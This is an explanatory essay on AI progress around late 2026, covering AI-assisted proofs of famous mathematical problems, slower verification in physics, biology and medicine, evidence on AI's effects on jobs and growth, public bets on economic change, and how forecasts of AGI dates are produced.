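Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. In early October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that excludes them from a quarter of it, an eighth on each side. This limits the error in the estimated number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8) (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). For primes below 10^16, the error could be up to about 10^14, whereas under the full hypothesis it would be up to about 10^8. The mathematician Frank Calegari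 said nobody had imagined proving something so strong without also proving the full hypothesis.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, began with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered the search towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because a specialist chose much of the route, the result doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone.

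Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. They confirmed that the statement was right. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already included a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
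2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

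This establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give mathematicians an explanation they can follow. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within a week Luke Sernau and collaborators had cut the code to roughly 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

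People may also have been close to a proof. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams reported in late November that mathematicians were still working through it.

### Navier–Stokes and the focusing of waves

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth could reach a point where the equations no longer give a smooth solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

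In the agents' example, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as TVP World explains. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof resolves it. But the September result didn't settle whether a fluid could break down without one. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

Navier–Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Formal recognition could take years, and in late November the institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open. The delay is due to slow peer review, not a known fault in either proof.

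Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on their own Navier–Stokes proof before OpenAI announced its result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the credit dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Credit also matters when judging how sudden AI progress is, because a model that builds on an almost finished human idea has made a smaller advance than one that starts from nothing.

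The local smoothing conjecture is less famous but shows more clearly how far AI went beyond earlier work. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually much less focused than at their peak. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) gives the history. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in all dimensions on 18 October 2026 by introducing a new auxiliary equation. This also settled Kakeya in all dimensions, and the Lean proof was ready the next day.

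### Was this a jump?

AI Impacts measures a jump against an earlier trend, but AI had no record of solving prominent open problems before May 2026. A broader measure is how quickly anyone solves the Clay problems. People solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the quarter-century after the institute announced them in 2000. The next two proofs came less than eleven weeks apart. At the earlier rate, those two would have taken about fifty years, which is enough for a moderate discontinuity. But one solved problem is too few to establish a trend, so this discontinuity wouldn't count as robust.

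Test scores suggest smoother progress. Todd reports that AI had reached 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If the log-odds of success on the hardest tier had risen evenly from July 2025 to September 2026, the score on that tier would have risen by less than three percentage points in the first month and by almost twelve in the seventh. Most people would experience this as a sudden improvement, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate. That rate would still be extraordinarily fast.

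In its announcement, OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as a "step-function improvement on many benchmarks." The model may well have been a real leap, but OpenAI hasn't shown how its internal models' results changed from month to month.

The October release is the best evidence about how widely this ability extends. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech and colleagues collected the details:

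- OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them.
- It said that 63% of the 372 were fully solved, which is about 6% of the original 4,000. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.
- Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which is normal for new mathematics.
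- A typical result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. The partial Riemann result was an exception, because OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for it.

The model solved 6% of a list of major open problems for the price of a laptop each, which is remarkable. But it failed to solve most of the list, so even in mathematics AI isn't solving everything at once. Some of the suddenness came from OpenAI releasing hundreds of results on the same day.

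A better test of the pace would use problems chosen in advance and a fixed amount of computing. Burnham describes such a test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, with 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026. If later models solve a few more each time, progress is gradual at that level of difficulty. If one model solves most of them, the result is much harder to explain as steady improvement.

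Present evidence suggests that AI's mathematical ability has climbed very steeply and passed the level needed to solve famous problems. This looked like a jump to people who follow only those problems, because they had not seen the earlier progress.

### Why did mathematics come first?

A computer can automatically check a proof written in Lean. This suits reinforcement learning, because no person has to grade the model's attempts. Automatic checking also helps when the model is working on a new problem, because a company can run many attempts and keep only those that pass.

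Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 10,000 independent attempts, about ten would be right, and a perfect checker would identify them. A checker that also accepted 1% of wrong attempts would pass about a hundred wrong answers too, and someone would have to separate them from the right ones. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents weren't independent, because they coordinated with one another, but they benefited from reliable checking in the same way.

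Automatic checking is only part of the explanation. Outside mathematicians checked the unit-distance proof, which came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and a model can write down every step of its work. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Experts had settled that beforehand for the Riemann hypothesis, but when Anthropic published a Lean proof about the complexity of algebraic calculations in November, it admitted that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the original claims.

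A correct proof does not immediately produce understanding or useful technology. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that mathematicians say they are learning little from the Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. One of those results disproves a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems, but Yang notes that finding and using the faster algorithms it permits will still take a lot of work.

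### What happens where checking is slow?

Theoretical physics is close to mathematics, but its claims also have to describe the real world. In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat describes it as unverified and actively contested. A computer could check the algebra, but that wouldn't show that gravity works this way.

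In biology, AI can greatly speed up analysis, while experiments remain almost as slow as before. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that thousands of agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists still have to test.

OpenAI's protein work of November 2026 included laboratory tests. Its GPT-6 models designed proteins meant to attach to particular targets, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. That rate is high enough to be useful, because if every design had an independent 11% chance, a laboratory would need to test only about twenty for a 90% chance of finding one that binds. But a protein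 that binds its target in a dish may still be useless or harmful as a medicine, and testing for that takes far longer.

It can also be hard to tell which discoveries AI made itself. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Even if the agents found the enzymes unaided, nobody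 knew in early October what the enzymes do, and working that out is the slow part of the research.

Ordinary research work has a similar problem, because people have to judge the result. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and none met the required standard. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. METR's judgment tasks gave similar results. These tests are small and their standards are high, but they make it hard to argue that a model able to prove famous theorems must be equally good at everything else.

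The difference also appears in work that people don't grade. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.1 on software. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a benchmark covering eleven fields, including biology, chip design and materials science. But a low score on a new test is weak evidence that progress will be slow, since scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier started at about 5%.

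### Could AI end all disease within a decade?

Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI could end all disease in five to ten years, but that depends on trials in people, the slowest kind of checking. A new drug normally goes through three phases of these trials. The first mainly tests safety, the second tests for signs that the drug works, and the third tests it on a much larger group.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined the trial results of AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. The molecules had succeeded in 80 to 90% of first-phase trials, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase they succeeded about 40% of the time, roughly the usual rate, though only ten molecules had got that far. This suggests that AI was helping chemists make safer molecules but hadn't yet made them much better at choosing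 which biological process to target.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a twelve-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

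These drugs predate the models that proved theorems in 2026, so newer AI may choose targets much better. That would raise the success rate but not necessarily shorten the trials. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. An AI that did all the laboratory work instantly would reduce the total from ten years to six. To end all disease within a decade, researchers would need to find treatments for thousands of conditions in the first few years, and nearly all of them would have to work the first time.

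Better simulations, earlier signs of whether a drug is working and faster regulators could shorten drug trials. But some diseases take years to develop. A treatment meant to prevent Alzheimer's, for example, has to be given to healthy people long before anyone can see whether it works.

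## How quickly would jobs and the economy change?

Jobs might change much faster than medicine does. A new medicine needs years of trials in people, but most office work has no such requirement. If an AI model learned to do a job that people already do from home, an employer could start using it the same week.

### The case for abrupt replacement

It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate an accountant, who can then work for only a few clients at a time. A company with a good AI accountant could run as many copies as it had computers for. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, point out that firms can duplicate a trained model at scale, and that its training data doesn't wear out as machinery does. The copies wouldn't need new factories or offices, and remote jobs are already done on computers.

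AI systems that could replace office workers would still need chips to run on. In the economic model behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), about 62% of American workers, roughly 100 million people, are knowledge workers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If office work needed similar computing power, OpenAI could already run enough AI to do perhaps a fifth of those jobs, provided it used its computers for nothing else. A shortage of chips might therefore slow an abrupt replacement of workers, but it wouldn't delay it by decades.

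Freethink's *The AGI economy is coming faster than you think* expects adoption to take "one to five years, not one to five decades". It argues that investment is enormous, employers are already testing replacements for workers, and governments are doing little to stop them.

### What Amodei predicted

The best-known warning of sudden job loss came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2025. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and, in Axios' wording, "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". He described one possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows at 10% a year, but a fifth of people have no job.

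In Axios's account of how this might happen, employers would notice the savings "almost overnight". They would stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace the staff they still had.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, traces the changes:

- **January 2026.** In an essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of people with very low pay or no work.
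- **May 2026.** He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive.
- **June 2026.** He warned again of lasting job loss, and called for wage insurance and possibly a universal basic income.

The June version was less definite than the original. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", but gave no percentage or date. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) said that some displacement might be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

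His original window, counted from May 2025, runs until May 2030, so nobody can call the warning false yet. In late November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still reported a five-year warning, now about "some" entry-level jobs. If people count from that article instead, the window would end in late 2031.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted much faster change. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his prediction from February 2026 that most white-collar tasks would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest.

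### Would cheaper work create more work?

Amodei's more hopeful argument in May 2026 relied on the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. Lichtenberg (2026) applies this to lawyers in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. If AI makes legal work cheaper, more people will pay for it, and firms may need at least as many lawyers as before.

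The effect on jobs depends on how much demand grows. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on each legal case, so that a lawyer can handle ten times as many. A firm would need the same number of lawyers only if it had ten times as many cases. If the number of cases tripled, it would need 30% as many lawyers.

Customers also need time to find new uses for a cheaper service, and workers need time to retrain. Amodei acknowledged that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. Even if new jobs eventually replace all the lost ones, they could come too late for the people who lost work.

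His more pessimistic argument is that AI might be able to do the new jobs as well. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could learn a trade that looms couldn't do. If AI broadly replicates human thought, it may also be able to do whatever office job a displaced accountant trains for next. People would still have physical work, at least until robots improve.

The economist Edwards, interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, thinks forecasts of mass job losses from AI badly underrate American workers' resilience. But she also says the United States is woefully unprepared for mass unemployment and should plan for it anyway.

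### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, made the main case for slow change in a 2025 essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that invention, product development and adoption each proceed at their own pace. A better model speeds up only part of this process. Researchers might need only a few months to train an AI model that can read medical scans. Another company must then turn it into a product that works with hospital records and fails safely. After that, regulators have to approve it, insurers have to decide who pays when it misses a tumour, and doctors have to learn when to trust it. A hospital gets the full benefit only after it has reorganised its staff around the new tool.

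Electricity is their main historical example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which didn't improve much. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, as well as managers and workers who knew how to use the new layout. The economic historian Warren Devine estimated in 1983 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about 78% in 1929.

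### Ten years or two?

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. If electric motors followed such a curve, Devine's figures imply that they took about thirty years to go from 10% to 90% use.

| Years after use reaches 10% | Thirty-year curve | Ten-year curve | Two-year curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 15% | 50% |
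| 2 | 13% | 21% | 90% |
| 5 | 19% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | 26% | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose full adoption lets an occupation manage with 30% fewer people. On the ten-year curve, adoption rises by 11 percentage points in its fastest year, so employers would need to cut about 3% of jobs that year. They could probably do that by not replacing everyone who retires or moves on. On the two-year curve, adoption rises by 50 points in its fastest year, and employers would need to cut 15% of jobs, which would almost certainly mean mass layoffs.

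A gradual transition over ten years would still be hard on young people. Established workers might see little change, while graduates looked for jobs that no longer existed. We should therefore expect fewer openings for beginners at the start of either a gradual transition or the sudden one that Axios described.

### Does AI's faster uptake weaken the comparison?

Factories had to install electric motors and often move walls, whereas an office can get AI through a web browser. But Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that instant access to a tool is different from meaningful integration. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that in March people were using AI for only a fraction of the work it could do.

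Programming is the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI early and already did all their work on computers. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that four years earlier AI could hardly write code that made sense, but that it now wrote most of the code leading AI firms used. That is far closer to the two-year curve than to the history of electric motors, though these firms make the tools and are unusually keen to use them.

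Even in programming, the amount of code can increase faster than the amount of finished work, because the steps that AI hasn't sped up limit the overall gain, as they do in AI research. Anthropic itself said that its engineers' eightfold increase in code overstated their gain in productivity.

Programmers' rapid adoption of AI weakens the comparison with electricity, though it doesn't overturn it. Workers can start using AI within a few years or even months, so a thirty-year delay looks unlikely in offices. But it probably takes longer for workers to get more done with AI, and longer still for employers to need fewer people.

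Farboodi and colleagues suggest another reason why automation could start fast and finish slowly. In their model, AI needs data about each task, and firms generate that data by doing the task. Sectors with plenty of data automate first, produce still more data and pull further ahead. Progress in other sectors depends on how useful that data is for their work.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, when the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, in proportion to some power of the time elapsed. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it might be 40% in year five and 20% in year ten, and would not reach 10% until year twenty. People would keep some tasks that AI could do because human labor would be cheaper than running the AI. If firms can invest in more capital, growth becomes explosive, although wages eventually stop rising.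 Like any model of this kind, it shows possible patterns but does not predict when they would occur.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who expects AI to transform the world, also distinguishes what AI can do from how much it is used. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten.

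However, a slow start wouldn't show that AI is an ordinary technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says this doesn't mean it will continue to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues point out that a capable enough AI might also help deploy itself.

### Has employment begun to fall?

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate had fared no worse on unemployment than less exposed workers. Lichtenberg notes that overall unemployment was 4.2% in June, that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Anthropic, as an AI company, has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but McCrory's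 finding also undercut a warning from its own chief executive.

McCrory thinks AI's uneven abilities explain this. He found no occupation in the US Department of Labor's catalogue in which Claude handled every task, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

Unemployment figures can miss early damage. Someone who can't find a first job in software might take a job in a shop or go back to university, and would not count as unemployed. So researchers also look at how many young people work in occupations exposed to AI.

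The most worrying result comes from payroll records. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a fall of about 11% in the most exposed ones would produce the same gap.

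Such a gap can come from layoffs or from weaker hiring. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* uses a monthly household survey, with data up to September 2026, to examine how young people move into and out of exposed jobs. It subtracts the change among people aged 30 to 49, so that a slump affecting everyone in an occupation isn't mistaken for a problem specific to the young.

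Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 14%. The result was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. In the same summary, the consultancy reports that three datasets showed no detectable rise in total unemployment.

Weaker hiring may also have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Cautious employers often stop recruiting beginners first, so comparing young workers with older ones doesn't fully isolate the effect of AI. AI has probably made it somewhat harder to get a first job in some occupations, but nobody has reliably measured how much harder.

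### What would sudden replacement look like?

In an ordinary recession, people lose jobs because customers buy less, and total output falls. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, output would stay steady or grow while employment fell, so output per worker would rise sharply. Unemployment would also rise much more among office workers than among nurses or construction workers, and would affect experienced workers as well as beginners.

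Anthropic's economists, with Anton Korinek and Chad Jones, have put numbers on this. Their model treats each job as a bundle of tasks that AI can speed up, take over or leave alone, and allows for new tasks and for the time people need to change occupation. Anthropic gives three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Has about as much impact as the internet | Can do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it without AI | Does nearly all of most knowledge work by itself |
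| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Knowledge workers' wages | Rise | Roughly flat | Fall by more than 10% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, annual growth reaches about 15% and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%. That unemployment rate is near the bottom of Amodei's range, even though the scenario probably requires AI that improves itself and companies that adopt it quickly. Unemployment falls among workers outside knowledge work because, for example, cheap designs and permits lead to more building projects and more jobs for builders.

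The economists don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out recessions, financial crises, government responses and highly capable robots, any of which could make job losses much larger or smaller. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology.

By the summer of 2026, the United States looked nothing like the extreme scenario. Unemployment was low, and it had not risen among workers exposed to AI relative to other workers. Workers overall still received about 60% of national income. The clearest warning sign was weaker hiring of young workers.

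AI could still suddenly begin to replace workers. Unemployment would have to rise by about one and a half percentage points a year from its June 2026 level to reach 10% by May 2030. It rose faster in the 2008 financial crisis, doubling from 5% to 10% in about two years. Most of the employment evidence also predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026.

The overall unemployment rate could hide a serious problem for a long time. If unemployment doubled from 3% to 6% in the most exposed occupations, and those occupations made up a quarter of the workforce, the national rate would rise by only 0.75 percentage points. Economists would see the change much sooner in figures for individual occupations.

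### Has AI made the economy grow faster?

Some commentators point out that data-centre construction makes up a very large share of recent growth in American output. They subtract it and conclude that the economy would have grown much more slowly without it. Matthew Yglesias objects that in a dynamic market economy, some of the same workers and money would have gone into other projects if nobody had built the data centres.

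Growth from construction is also weak evidence that AI can replace workers, because a company has to pay for a data centre years before it knows how useful the AI inside it will be. If AI were already doing a large share of office work, we would expect productivity to rise clearly and quickly. Economists disagree about how much effect is visible so far. In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI's impact is hard to see in national statistics, but some reviewers thought this understated what the data already showed.

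### Bets on a normal economy

Several people have bet on how soon jobs and the economy will change. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes one such bet. Vasco Grilo risked $2,000 to gain $1,000 if American unemployment in 2027 is below 8%, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above two thirds.

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the economy would still be "normal" three years later. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his reason for using economic figures, which is that terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer would have to be right on all 17 conditions on 14 February 2029. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, lists them, and these ten bear most directly on work and growth:

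| Measure | What deBoer needs |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No higher than 18% |
| People aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | At least 68% |
| Any single official occupational category | Has lost less than half its jobs |
| Output, after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Labour productivity | Grows by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three |
| Share prices (S&P 500) | Between 60% below and 225% above their February 2026 level |
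| Average yearly inflation | Between −2% and 18% |
| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
| Developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | Down by no more than 45% |
| Median pay in computing and mathematical jobs | Down by no more than 60% after inflation |

The other seven cover the extra pay that graduates earn, inequality of income and wealth, company profits and the dominance of the largest firms.

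Most of these limits are very wide. Unemployment could reach 17%, well inside Amodei's range, and the economy could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking deBoer's conditions. A win for deBoer would therefore rule out an economic upheaval by early 2029, but not a severe crisis for office workers.

Alexander turned down the three-year deadline. His median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, and he thought AGI might take a few more years to have effects this large, so he offered the same bet for 2036. This is reasonable for someone who expects a delay between capability and use, but it postpones the test by seven years.

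Forecasters on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance on his original terms. The remaining 39% includes outcomes short of upheaval, because he loses if even one condition fails. If the conditions were independent, a 3% chance of failure on each would reduce his chance of winning to about 60%. The condition about occupational categories is probably the most likely to fail, because some categories are very small. zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except that one.

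In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't win the bet.

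At those odds, the bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if they put the chance of such growth above 20%, and for Moll's side if they put it lower. The threshold is close to the growth rate that Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches by 2030. If no quarter meets the threshold, Moll and Ho will collect in early 2034.

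## How are dates for AGI produced, and why do they differ so much?

Official statistics will settle the bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's. No comparable statistic exists for AGI, so every date for it depends on judgment. Some forecasters collect the judgments of many people. Others extend a measurable trend and use judgment to decide what level would count as AGI. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century.

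### Asking AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

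Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast for machines being able to do every *occupation* was later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

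Most of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations probably comes from how AI Impacts asked the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

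Smaller changes to the question also affect the dates. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a set number of years. The second question tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The date also depends on how the answers are averaged. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 41%, but the median is 20%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines choices like this one, including whether to merge the questions about tasks with those about occupations. Merging them gives a later date than the usually quoted 2047.

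The dates also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey by the website AI Digest that used almost the same definition as AI Impacts' question about tasks. Half the respondents expected machines that met this definition by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People who already think AGI is close and dangerous are probably keener to fill in a survey about it.

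AI Impacts' 2023 answers are now mainly useful as history, because researchers gave them before reasoning models existed. They do show how fast opinion was moving, since a year earlier the answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. AI Impacts collected new answers in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described those results as "coming soon".

### Panels and forecasting platforms

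A standing panel lets researchers ask the same people again as AI changes. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel, LEAP, in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

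People often quote the 2050 figure without the "if". Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, which is half of 80%. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

LEAP's experts don't think AI has to meet this definition to change the world. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture, while the median expert's figures imply only about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039.

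Forecasting platforms let anyone take part and update their forecasts at any time. On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. On Manifold, they trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

A platform needs a question that can eventually be settled, so it has to replace "AGI" with a list of specific achievements. Sarma and colleagues think this makes platform dates earlier, because a narrow list is easier to satisfy than a broad idea of general intelligence. Market prices are also less reliable for distant dates, because traders have little reason to correct them. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays a dollar in 2060 if AGI hasn't arrived. Even a trader certain of winning would earn only about 2% a year, and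 could do better with a savings account.

Smaller groups of forecasters can publish a joint forecast without a prediction market. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that one such group, Sentinel, in November moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

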